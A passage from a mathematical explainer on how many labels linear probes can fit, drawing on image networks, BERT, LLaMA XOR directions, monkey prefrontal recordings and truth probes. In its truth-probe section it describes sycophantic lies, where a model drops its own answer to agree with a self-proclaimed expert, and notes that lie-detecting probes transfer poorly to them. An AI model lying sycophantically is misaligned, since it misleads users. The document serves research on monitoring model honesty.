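The formula for balls assumes the centres are unrelated. In a real model, the centres for "spaniel" and "terrier" probably lie close together. This helps when both breeds share a label, such as "animal", but random labelling gives them different labels half the time.

Suppose that all the centres share a large component, so that the cosine between any two is 0.75. This component adds the same amount to every category's score, so it cannot help separate plus from minus. Only the remainder of each centre is useful, and its length is √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5 times the original. The balls stay the same size, so a radius of 0.5 is effectively a radius of 1. In the table, this lowers the capacity from about 850 categories to about 390, so ignoring the correlation would overestimate the capacity by a factor of more than two.

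Correlated centres reduce the capacity only when the categories have some width. If each category is a single point, correlation doesn't change the capacity, because Cover's count is the same for all points in general position.

Cohen and colleagues corrected for the correlation by projecting out the few directions that the centres share and applying the theory to what remains. As a check, they moved the centres in image networks to random positions without changing the shapes of the clouds. Capacity rose, especially in the first layers, where the centres are most strongly correlated.

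Correlated axes instead raise the capacity. Suppose every category varies along the same 20 directions, for example because all requests vary in length and politeness in the same way. A head can then give those directions zero weight, which leaves 4,076 dimensions and a capacity of at least 8,152 categories. If each category had its own 20 axes, the capacity would fall to about 200 for very large balls. Albert Wakhloo and co-authors extended the theory in 2022 to spheres with both kinds of correlation. They found that correlating the centres has the same effect as moving the spheres closer together, while correlating the axes has the same effect as shrinking them. Cohen and colleagues found that correlated axes made little difference in the image networks they studied.

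### Measurements in image networks

An effective radius and dimension can summarise real clouds even though they are not balls. The plane with the widest margin depends on at most one point from each cloud, called its *anchor point*, which may lie between actual members. The anchor point changes with the random labelling. The spread of a cloud's anchor points around its centre determines its effective radius, and the spread of their directions determines its effective dimension. Cohen and colleagues closely approximated the capacity of the original clouds by putting these two values into the formula for balls.

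The experiments used AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, three networks that classify photographs from ImageNet. Each experiment used 50 image classes, such as giant pandas, and 4,096 randomly chosen activations from each layer. One version used all of the roughly 1,000 images per class, and another used only the 10% that AlexNet recognised most confidently.

To measure capacity directly, they projected the activations onto fewer and fewer random dimensions until a plane could separate only half of the random labellings of the 50 classes. The results agreed well with the theory. Capacity per dimension changed little with the number of classes once there were about 50, which supports extrapolating to larger numbers of classes.

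In AlexNet, with the most recognisable images, the effective dimension D fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last layer, and the radius R fell from above 1.4 in the raw pixels to 0.8. With D = 80 and R = 1.4, the formula for balls gives about 77 categories for 4,096 dimensions. With D = 20 and R = 0.8, it gives about 490. These figures are rough because they use average values for differently shaped clouds.

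The pixel figure is close to the 82 categories expected for unstructured clouds of 100 points. In the theory, such a cloud has a radius of √(π−1), about 1.46, and a dimension of about 73, close to the values for pixels. For a linear head, the pixels of 100 panda photographs share hardly more structure than those of 100 unrelated photographs.

In the last layer, a head with 4,096 weights can fit random labels for 490 categories of 100 images each. That is 49,000 images, six times as many as it could be expected to fit if each image had its own random label. This is possible because all the images in a category share a label, so only 490 labels are chosen independently.

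Controls indicate that this improvement comes from training. In an untrained AlexNet, capacity barely rose from layer to layer. When Cohen and colleagues shuffled the images among the classes, capacity stayed at the level of the raw pixels throughout the trained network. Most of the gain occurred in the last few layers. VGG-16, which is deeper and more accurate than AlexNet, had a higher final capacity.

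The decrease in dimension raised capacity more than the decrease in radius did. Balls with each layer's measured dimension but the pixel layer's radius had 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. With each layer's measured radius but the pixel layer's dimension, capacity improved only slightly.

The experiments also included categories each made by shifting or shearing a single photograph. For the widest range of distortions, capacity rose almost a hundredfold from the pixels to the last layer.

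### Measurements in language models

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to BERT and four other early language models. Its categories included the 80 most frequent words in a newspaper collection, 33 parts of speech and 61 kinds of meaning. Each category was a sample of 50 words in context.

BERT learns by predicting hidden words. When a word was hidden, the capacity for words, parts of speech and kinds of meaning rose from layer to layer, as each layer added information about the missing word. When the word was visible, the capacity for words started high and fell steeply because, as in ELMo, each layer mixes more context into a word's vector, which widens the cloud of vectors for that word. The capacity for kinds of meaning fell only about a tenth as much.

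When words were visible, the capacity for parts of speech fell across BERT's layers, yet probes trained on 80% of the data became more accurate. Probes trained on 10% became less accurate. Mamou and colleagues explain that the clouds for different parts of speech overlap more overall, while the uses of each individual word move apart, which a probe can use if it has enough examples. In line with this, capacity rose across the layers for 25 ambiguous words, such as "back" and "cut", that can each be at least three parts of speech.

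Researchers have since applied the method to newer models, though with meaningful labels. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured capacity as how well one category of sentences, such as joyful ones, separates from the others. Capacity was higher when the prompt contained labelled examples than when it contained a written instruction, even when the model's answers were less accurate. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on the examples chosen, but capacity in the final layer hardly changed. The poor answers therefore came mainly from the model's own readout, and a separately trained head might have done better on the same activations.

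In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) measured how capacity changed while Ministral 3 8B, an open-weight model, solved logic problems in writing. Each of the 256 problems combined 31 true-or-false operations. For each operation, they split the 256 activation vectors into two groups by the operation's correct result and calculated how many random dimensions a plane would need to separate the groups. They defined capacity as 2 divided by this number. For 256 unstructured points, the number would be 128 and the capacity about 0.016.

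Capacity for an operation peaked just before the model wrote the result, dropped almost to the random level, and peaked again, less sharply, when a later operation used the result. Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern. But a linear probe could still read the result with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations. Chun and colleagues conclude that the model retains the information but no longer keeps it ready for use. A head can still read a result when capacity is low, because training lets a probe find the few directions that matter, while a random projection mostly misses them if they are weak.

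Neither study assigned random labels to many categories, so the capacities they reported don't show how many categories a head on a current model could fit with arbitrary labels.

### What training changes

Mamou and colleagues also trained BERT further to identify parts of speech, and measured the capacity for those categories as training progressed. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose with it:

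| Training steps | Capacity per dimension | Categories with BERT's 768 dimensions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | about 69 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.100 | about 77 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.136 | about 105 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.236 | about 181 | 0.87 |

If each category were an unstructured cloud of 50 points, the capacity would be 0.04 categories per dimension, or about 31 categories for a head with 768 weights. The head stayed the same size, but training changed the network beneath it, which moved its representations of words with the same part of speech closer together. Each category therefore used up fewer of the head's dimensions.

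A network can also form tight clouds of activations for categories that have no meaning. Cory Stephenson and co-authors reported in 2021 that when image networks memorise wrong labels, the clouds for those labels shrink in radius and dimension, mainly in the deeper layers. Resetting the last few layers to their weights from earlier in training restored performance on new images. High capacity for a set of categories therefore shows that the network groups inputs that way, but the grouping may be arbitrary and memorised.

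The limit remains two labels per dimension, or 1,536 for BERT, however tight the categories become. After 50 steps, the parts of speech had reached about an eighth of that limit.

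## Every combination of a few known features

Inputs can sometimes be sorted by a few known features. A chatbot's reply, for example, may be polite or rude, right or wrong, and short or long, which gives eight kinds of reply. In general, m yes/no features define 2^m kinds, which experimenters call *conditions*. A developer might want a head that picks out any chosen set of conditions, such as replies that are either polite and right or rude and short. A head can do this for every possible set only if it has at least one weight per condition, so a head with 4,096 dimensions can handle at most 12 features.

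### Counting the dimensions

Each feature is coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no. If a layer has one direction for feature a and another for feature b, a head with a bias can produce scores of the form c + w₁a + w₂b. The four conditions correspond to the corners of a square, and the head can fit 14 of their 16 labellings, all except XOR and its negation.

A third direction that carries the product ab supplies the missing two, because the XOR label is simply −ab:

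| Condition | Constant | a | b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a yes, b yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a yes, b no | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| a no, b yes | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| a no, b no | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so all 16 labellings are separable.

The model does not have to compute XOR itself to provide this direction. Suppose that it stores "a and b" along a direction of its own, with the value +1 when both features are present and −1 otherwise. Then

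$$-ab = a + b - 1 - 2\,(a\ \text{and}\ b),$$

so a head can read XOR too. It is not enough that a head could work out "a and b" by adding the two features and applying a threshold, because a linear head has no way to apply a threshold first and then continue adding.

For m features there are 2^m such products, counting the constant, the single features, the pairs, the triples and so on. A linear head on all of them can fit every labelling. A head with fewer weights cannot, because a linear head's VC dimension equals its number of weights.

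| Features | Conditions | Possible labellings | Separable with one direction per feature | Dimensions needed for all, plus a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 15 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 94,572 | 31 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2^4,096 | fewer than 2^144 | 4,095 |

The eight combinations of three features are the corners of a cube, which are not in general position because four of them lie on each face. Cover's formula, which assumes general position, would give 128 separable labellings with four weights.

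Fitting every labelling with a thirteenth feature would require 8,191 dimensions. If the head only has to fit half of the labellings, it can handle exactly one more feature, because 13 features define 8,192 conditions and a head with 4,096 activations and a bias has a capacity of 8,194. These calculations treat each condition as a single point. Treating each one as a cloud of points can lower these limits but not raise them.

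A head can handle more features if it has to read fewer combinations of them. If it only has to read single features and XORs of two features, 90 features need 1 + 90 + 4,005 = 4,096 weights with independent directions. If it has to read the XOR of every subset of m features, a theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that it needs at least 2^(m/2) weights, even if the directions overlap, so a head with 4,096 dimensions can't do this for more than 24 features.

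### XOR directions in LLaMA

A language model probably tracks far more than 24 features, so it cannot have a readable XOR for every subset of them, but it could have one for many pairs. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that such XORs were common, though not that every pair had one. Sam Marks thought the idea was absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but reported in 2024 that Shah had been right.

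Marks used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", some of them false, and a negated version of each. He put "Alice:" before half of the statements and their negations and "Bob:" before the rest. This gives three features: whether the speaker is Alice, whether the statement contains "not", and whether it is true. He then trained linear probes on the layer 14 activations of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B at the full stop.

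The XOR of the first two features is true for Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones. A probe read it from held-out statements with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, although a model has no obvious use for that combination. Marks got the same result when he moved the names to the end, and when he used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". He also split the statements into plain and negated groups and subtracted each group's average activation vector from its members. This stops a linear probe from detecting "not", but the probes could still read the XOR of "not" with the other features.

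Marks trained each probe on 2,400 statements (80% of the data) in a layer with 5,120 dimensions. A linear probe with fewer examples than dimensions can fit almost any labels, so the evidence is the accuracy on the other 600 statements. Memorising individual statements would not have improved that accuracy. A statement and its negation have the same speaker, so their XOR labels are opposite, and a probe that recognised a city from its training data would tend to get the held-out negation wrong.

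As a control, Marks scrambled the model by shuffling the weights within each parameter table. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" in the scrambled model, because the same word still produced the same input vector. Their accuracy on the XOR of the two did not exceed 75%, the score of a probe that detects whether either word is present, since OR agrees with XOR in three of the four conditions. The XOR direction in the original model therefore depends on what the model learned. One commenter doubted that the control ruled out an accidental origin, since only a trained network would be expected to build general-purpose representations.

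Another objection was that some probes on the scrambled model scored well below 50%, which should not happen with a sound test. Marks and the objector traced this to the small, exactly balanced dataset. For example, if five of ten statements about India are true, a random split that puts more true than false ones in the training set leaves more false than true ones in the test set. A probe that learns to label statements about India as true then does worse than guessing. Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 texts as a check.

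XOR directions evidently don't appear for every pair of features in every model. One researcher tested the XOR of speaker's name and sentiment on 100,000 Amazon reviews, using an unnamed internal model. Probes exceeded 90% on each feature but reached at most 75% on the XOR, about what a probe computing "or" would score, though the researcher called the result low-confidence. In Pythia-70m, which has 70 million weights, another team found an XOR score above 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

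*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained a probe for each feature in two Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million weights, and tried to compute combinations of features from the probes' scores. In every layer tested, "and" and majority votes needed only weighted sums of the scores, XOR needed products of two scores, and the XOR of three features needed products of three. But the scores contain only the directions of the single features, so algebra already guarantees that a weighted sum of them cannot give XOR. The result therefore does not refute Marks's, because Marks's probes read the whole activation vector, which may contain a further direction.

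### How an XOR direction can mislead a probe

Marks worried about what this implies for probes that have to work on new kinds of input. Suppose a probe learns to detect a from examples in which b is always absent, such as true and false statements that are never about geography. On these examples, "a" and "a XOR b" are the same label, so training doesn't favor either label's direction. But when b is present, the two labels are opposite.

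How much damage this does depends on the strengths of the two directions. Let a shift the activations by ±s along one direction, let the XOR shift them by ±t along another at right angles to it, and let every direction have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best probe for the training examples weights the directions in proportion to s and t. Its accuracy on new examples without b and on examples with b is

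$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{s^2+t^2}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2-t^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}\right).$$

| Strength of a | Strength of XOR | Accuracy when b is absent, as in training | Accuracy when b is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 99.4% | 75.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 99.9% | 24.1% |

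A stronger XOR direction raises accuracy on familiar examples and lowers it on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary held-out test draws its examples from the same source as the training set, so it would measure only the improvement.

In practice, probes often transfer to new kinds of input. Marks's probe for true statements worked on Bob's statements after training only on Alice's, although it transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones. Shah suggested that this transfer happens because the model represents basic features more strongly than their combinations. In the table, a probe for a feature twice as strong as the XOR still transfers well. Marks's data partly support this explanation, since "not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third strongest directions of variation, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

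Several things could explain why the XOR direction exists but is weak. A model may represent feature a slightly differently when feature b is present, for instance because the two compete for the same internal components. Any such systematic difference adds a small multiple of ab to the activations. Marks thought it somewhat more likely that a probe adds up weak signals from many other features that happen to correlate with the XOR. In another researcher's toy experiment, random networks produced readable XORs only when the input repeated each feature many times.

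*Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small network that learns to compute "and" for pairs of inputs. The same circuit also makes XOR readable, but only with larger weights. A head needs weights of at most 4 on the combined outputs of the network's four groups of neurons to read a single input, and weights of up to 13.3 to read the XOR. The squared weights add up to about 46 for the single input and 267 for the XOR, so a penalty on squared weights is almost six times as high for the XOR. A penalised probe that could use either direction would therefore mostly use the single feature.

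Shah also pointed out that a system can fail in a similar way without XOR directions if some feature never varies in its training data. Marks replied that ordinary misleading correlations are at least easier to look for. If XOR directions are strong enough to matter, the training examples must vary in every feature the model represents, even those unrelated to the task. He also noted that a probe for a complicated property might succeed by combining simple facts about which words occur. For example, a probe for "this description of the review is correct" could use "contains 'great' XOR contains 'positive'".

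### Counting labellings in monkeys' brains

Neuroscientists had found the same geometry earlier. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and co-authors analysed 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. There were four choices for the first picture, three for the second and two kinds of memory test, which makes 24 conditions. Many neurons had *mixed selectivity*, meaning they responded to combinations, such as a particular picture shown second in only one kind of test.

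Rigotti and co-authors estimated how many of the 2^24 labellings of the 24 conditions a linear readout could produce on held-out trials, and defined the dimensionality as the base-2 logarithm of that number. The dimensionality reached its maximum of 24 with enough neurons, including artificial ones built by relabelling the recorded activity. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task gave fewer than eight dimensions, as expected, because the four pictures in each position provide three independent directions and the type of test adds one.

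When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality fell, although a decoder could still identify both pictures as well as it could on correct trials. The drop came from the part of the activity that was not a sum of responses to single aspects. In the two-feature example, that part is the ab direction.

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) uses a less demanding measure called *shattering dimensionality*. Monkeys saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button, under rules that switched without warning between two contexts. Context, correct action and whether a reward was due defined eight conditions. There are 35 ways to split eight conditions into two groups of four, if a labelling and its opposite count as one. Shattering dimensionality is the average held-out accuracy of a linear decoder over all 35 splits.

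The result is an accuracy, not a number of dimensions, and chance is 0.5. In the three brain areas studied, accuracy was 0.70 to 0.75 before the image appeared and 0.88 to 0.89 afterwards.

These numbers are easy to overrate, because a layout with no XOR direction can still average about 0.89. Suppose the eight conditions sit exactly on the corners of a cube, with one direction per feature and no noise. A plane can then produce only seven of the 35 splits: the three features and four kinds of majority vote. But the best plane still classifies seven of the eight corners correctly on another 24 splits, and six on the last four, so the average accuracy is 31/35, or 0.89.

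Because noise changes the comparison, Bernardi and colleagues simulated noisy box-shaped layouts, adjusting the sides until single features transferred between conditions as well as they did in the recordings. The real activity had a higher shattering dimensionality than any simulated box, so it must have contained directions for combinations of features.

### Every labelling, or a few examples

To measure transfer, experimenters train a decoder on some conditions and test it on others. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of a decoder that learns to tell red triangles from red circles and is then tested on blue ones. The test score is called *cross-condition generalisation performance*. For eight conditions, Bernardi and colleagues trained on three conditions from each side of a split, tested on the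 remaining two, and averaged the scores over all 16 choices of test conditions.

When a layout makes every labelling equally easy, a probe trained on some conditions learns nothing about the others. If all 2^m products have the same strength, the activation vectors of any two conditions are at right angles. The trained probe is a weighted sum of the vectors it was trained on, so it gives every other condition a score of zero before the bias is added. For 12 features, an experimenter would have to supply labelled examples of all 4,096 conditions. With only one direction per feature, a linear probe cannot fit XOR, but two conditions that differ only in a are enough to find the direction of a, and the probe then works on the other 4,094.

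Intermediate layouts can combine high shattering dimensionality with high transfer if the noise is low enough. In the two-feature example, if a has strength 4 and the XOR has strength 2, a decoder trained on all four conditions reads the XOR with 97.7% accuracy, and a probe for a trained only on examples without b is still 99.6% accurate when b is present. Halving both strengths, which has the same effect as doubling the noise, lowers these figures to 84% and 91%. Bernardi and colleagues likewise found in simulations that both properties were high for a wide range of distorted squares and cubes.

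In their recordings, decoders for context transferred well to new conditions in some cases and poorly in others. Shortly before an image appeared, a decoder trained on activity in the anterior cingulate cortex identified the context with about 90% accuracy, and with about 80% accuracy in new conditions. After the image appeared, a decoder trained on activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also reached about 90%, but its accuracy in new conditions was at chance. When the monkeys made mistakes, accuracy in new conditions dropped by 7 to 11 percentage points in all three areas, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not change significantly.

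Transfer can even fall below chance, as predicted in the last row of the strength table. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* trained a decoder to tell whether a player in a chasing game was on the left or right of the screen. The decoder was right 73% of the time on neural activity related to the prey the player was chasing, but only 32% of the time on activity related to the prey the player ignored. The neurons also encoded left and right for the ignored prey, but along a reversed axis.

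In other recordings, how well decoders transferred varied with learning and with the number of dimensions in use. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* studied monkeys that learned a rule with two sets of colours. It found that neurons sensitive to context in one set were at first not sensitive to it in the other. After training, they tended to be sensitive in both (r = 0.37), and a context decoder transferred between the sets. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* found that under high-frequency stimulation, cortical activity spread over more dimensions and decoders transferred less well.

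Bernardi and colleagues trained a small artificial neural network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. A linear decoder on the network's last hidden layer, which has 100 units, could read all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two groups of four, with an average accuracy of 96%. When the decoder was trained on some of the digits and tested on the rest, it did better than chance only for the two splits that the network had learned to report.

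*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies these measures to language models, again with eight conditions, and compares sessions with and without successful inference. Besides decoding and transfer, it uses a *parallelism score*, which requires no trained probe. Pairing each condition on one side of a split with one on the other side gives four difference vectors, and the score is the average cosine between them. Bernardi and colleagues take the highest average among the 24 possible pairings. The score is 1 for a feature on a perfect cube, and a high score usually goes with good transfer. Transfer can still be poor when the test conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions, because the difference vectors then point the same way but the boundary may miss the gap between the test conditions.

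## Probes for true and false statements

A truth probe is trained on a model's activations for statements labelled true or false. If the model represents truth, the labels are related to the activations, and a probe can fit more than two labels per dimension. But most truth probes are trained on far fewer than two statements per dimension. With so few statements, a probe could fit almost any labels, so a perfect fit doesn't show which property it has learned.

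### How a signal moves the threshold

*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) extended Cover's threshold to labels that depend partly on the inputs. In its model, the activations are normally distributed with any full-rank covariance. Each input has a true score u, a fixed weighted sum of its activations, and its label is plus with probability σ(u), where σ is the logistic function from the preference model. The signal strength γ is the standard deviation of u across inputs. At γ = 0 every label is a coin flip, and when γ is large the label nearly always matches the sign of u.

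Suppose that both labels are equally common and that N and d are large. The data then go from almost surely separable to almost surely inseparable at the point where

$$\frac{d}{N}=\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(tV-Z)_+^2\big].$$

Here V is the true score, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 and multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the label and the score have the same sign. Z is an independent standard normal variable, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero.

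The formula resembles Gardner's. An input lies at a distance Z − tV on the correct side of a plane that uses the true direction to a degree set by t and is otherwise random, so the bracket is the amount by which the input falls short. At the threshold, the squared shortfalls of all N inputs add up to d in both formulas.

Without a signal, V is just another standard normal variable, and tV − Z is normal with mean zero and variance 1 + t². Positive values account for half of its average square, which gives (1 + t²)/2. The minimum is ½, at t = 0, so the threshold is Cover's N = 2d. With a signal, the minimum has to be found numerically:

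| Signal γ | Best accuracy any probe could reach | Inputs per dimension at the threshold | Inputs for 4,096 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 8,192 |
| 1 | about 67% | 2.3 | about 9,300 |
| 2 | about 78% | 2.9 | about 11,900 |
| 5 | about 89% | 5.4 | about 22,100 |
| 10 | about 95% | 10.1 | about 41,000 |

A weak signal that makes labels 78% predictable raises the threshold by less than half, because the head still has to fit the other 22% without help from the signal. The threshold grows without limit as γ does.

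A probe can also fit more arbitrary labels when one label is more common than the other, even if the labels are unrelated to the inputs. If 90% of the labels are plus, the theoretical threshold is d/N = 0.255, or about 3.9 inputs per dimension. In Candès and Sur's simulations with 4,000 inputs, every such data set was separable when d/N was above 0.28, and none was when it was below 0.24. A lie detector trained on data with few lies can therefore fit nearly twice as many arbitrary labels as one trained on balanced data.

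Later work relaxes the assumptions. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) covers elliptical input distributions and other rules for generating the labels. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) covers two Gaussian clouds, one for each label, which may describe true and false statements more closely. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) allows clouds with many outliers, and recovers the value of 2 in the limit of Gaussian clouds so wide that their centres no longer matter.

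### Why an unpenalised logistic probe has no solution

Most truth probes use logistic regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i}\big).$$

Suppose w separates the training statements. Doubling w doubles every score, and since every score has the correct sign, every term in the sum shrinks. A statement that scores 2 on the correct side contributes 0.127 to the loss. At a score of 4 it contributes 0.018, and at 8 only 0.0003. The total approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so no finite weight vector minimizes the loss.

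If the classes overlap, every direction puts at least one statement on the wrong side. The loss from that statement grows in proportion to the weights, which keeps the weights finite. Candès and Sur cite a 1984 theorem by Albert and Anderson that logistic regression has a finite solution exactly when the classes overlap. Candès and Sur's threshold therefore also marks where logistic regression starts to have a finite solution.

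The two classes that a language-model probe is trained to distinguish are usually linearly separable. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for a separating plane in 28 layers for each of six data sets, which included factual statements, film reviews, hate speech and sarcastic headlines. They found one in 152 of the 168 cases, and may have missed others because their solver did not always converge. When a separating plane exists, the length of an unpenalised probe's weight vector depends on when training stops, and so do the probabilities it assigns.

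### Statements that the training set leaves open

A probe that fits its training statements may still be free to call a new statement true or false. Cover's proof already contains the number of such cases. Of the C(N,d) separable dichotomies of N points, C(N,d−1) allow either label for a new point. If every separable dichotomy is equally likely, the chance that a new point is ambiguous is

$$A=\frac{C(N,d-1)}{C(N,d)}.$$

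For four points in a plane through whose origin the boundary must pass, this is 2/8, or one quarter.

For large d, the ratio has a simple form. Both counts are sums of binomial coefficients, and the numerator has one term fewer. Below N = 2d, the sums already include most of the 2^(N−1) coin-flip sequences, so the missing term hardly matters and A is close to 1. (When N is less than d, A is exactly 1.) Above N = 2d, the last terms are the largest, and each is about (N−d)/d times the one before. Removing the last term from such a sum divides the total by roughly that factor, so

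$$A\approx\frac{d}{N-d}=\frac{1}{N/d-1}.$$

With 4,096 weights, about 98% of new points are ambiguous at two training points per dimension. The share falls to 50% at three points per dimension, 25% at five and 10% at eleven.

Marks's probes on LLaMA had fewer training statements than dimensions, so every new statement in general position was ambiguous, meaning that some weight vectors that fit the training data would label it true and others would label it false. The probes still classified held-out statements accurately. This can happen because a statement is ambiguous even if only a tiny fraction of the fitting vectors give it one of the labels, and training may never pick a vector from that fraction.

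When N exceeds d, the formula is only a rough guide for truth probes, because it averages over all separable dichotomies and the true labels are one unusual dichotomy.

### What chooses among the fitting directions

A penalty on large weights selects a single w. Any part of w perpendicular to all the training vectors makes w longer without changing any training score, so the penalised solution has no such part and is a weighted sum of the training vectors. If a new statement's vector has a part perpendicular to all the training vectors, that part doesn't affect the probe's score.

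Among the directions along which the training statements vary, the penalty favours those with high variance, for the same reason that they dominate the effective dimension. The probe therefore relies on whatever large difference separates the true training statements from the false ones. If several features agree on every training statement, the probe weights them by their strength, as in the XOR example.

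A probe trained only on statements without "not" may have learned to detect whether a city and country match, and it would then get every negated statement wrong. For example, it would correctly label "Calgary is in Canada" as true, but it would also label "Calgary is not in Canada" as true, because the city and country still match.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures probes by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, with 0.5 as chance. From layer 4 on, probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect on held-out simple facts. On negated facts, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they transferred well to negated facts. The held-out scores on simple facts gave no reason to choose the middle layers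 over layer 4.

This may be less of a problem in stronger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the direction that separates affirmative statements and the direction that works for truth in general become more consistent in more capable models.

The right baseline for such transfers is sometimes below chance. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains classifiers on the wording of statements alone, without a language model. These classifiers score close to 50% within most truth data sets. But a classifier trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y" gets 0% on statements of the form "x is smaller than y". Presumably it learns which numbers come first in true "larger" statements, and that rule always gives the wrong answer for "smaller" statements. A wording-only classifier trained on plain statements about cities gets 35% on negated ones.

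Earlier probes by Marks and Tegmark, trained on statements with "larger" and tested on statements with "smaller", scored 7% on Llama-2-13B and 55% on Llama-2-70B. Guessing would score about 50%, but a probe that relied on wording alone would score 0%. The 55% therefore suggests that the larger model's activations contained something that partly corrected for the reversal.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

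*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared more distant kinds of statement. Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro generated the statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction (about 1,200 of each), and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. They took 4,000 short descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour from an existing collection. They also included two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other kind, the prompt asks for what a dishonest person would say, so a true statement breaks the instruction.

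The main model was Llama-3.3-70B, whose activation vectors have 8,192 dimensions. The probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out statements of the kind they were trained on. They transferred well among the five kinds of truth, but their AUROC dropped to about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. A probe trained on the dishonest-person statements did worse than chance on the five kinds of truth, with an AUROC of about 0.28.

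A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on each of them, so there is a direction that works for all of them, and training on narrower sets had not singled it out. Ying and colleagues found several such directions. They trained a probe on all kinds of truth, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, each classified every kind of truth well. After removing the general directions, they could still find others that worked for one kind of truth and were close to chance on the rest.

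Probes trained on factual kinds of truth transferred less well to sycophantic lies in Llama models that had been fine-tuned into chat assistants. Their AUROC on these lies was 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.62 in the 70-billion chat version and 0.59 in the 8-billion chat version. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore not work on the next.

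To predict which probes would transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their weight vectors by

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test set. Across pairs of data sets, this measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer performance, against 56% for the ordinary cosine.

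The ordinary cosine between two probes' weight vectors can misstate how similar their scores are, because it counts directions in which the activations hardly vary. For example, if two activations are always equal, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second give identical scores, even though their weight vectors are at right angles. In Ying and colleagues' data, the effective dimension was below 100, so two probes could differ in thousands of weights with little effect on their scores.

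The adjusted measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test set. One probe was trained on the test domain and is nearly always right there, so the other must also do well if their scores correlate. The measure explains transfer after the fact, but a developer can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on a new kind of lie, because computing it requires labelled examples of that kind of lie.

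This affects how to read *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), which trained truth probes on several question-answering tasks. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, and probes transferred only when their directions were aligned. The paper calls directions with a cosine below 0.5 nearly orthogonal, but random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. If the activations varied equally in all directions and the labels were noise-free, a probe with a cosine of 0.5 to the correct direction would be 67% accurate. The probes did fail to transfer between some tasks, but the cosines alone do not show that the tasks share no truth direction.

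Decoding truth from a direction also does not show that the model uses that direction. When Ying and colleagues added directions specific to one kind of truth to the activations, the model became more confident in correct answers, but adding the general direction slightly reduced its performance.

### Tuning the penalty

RAPTOR, Gao and colleagues' method, is ridge-penalised logistic regression. It scales every activation to unit variance, tries 100 penalty strengths, keeps the one with the best validation accuracy, and refits the probe on the training and validation data together.

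They analyse it in the same kind of model as Candès and Sur, with Gaussian activations and a logistic true score. The learned weight vector has a part along the true direction, of length a, and a part at right angles to it, of length b. With m = a/b, the accuracy on new inputs is

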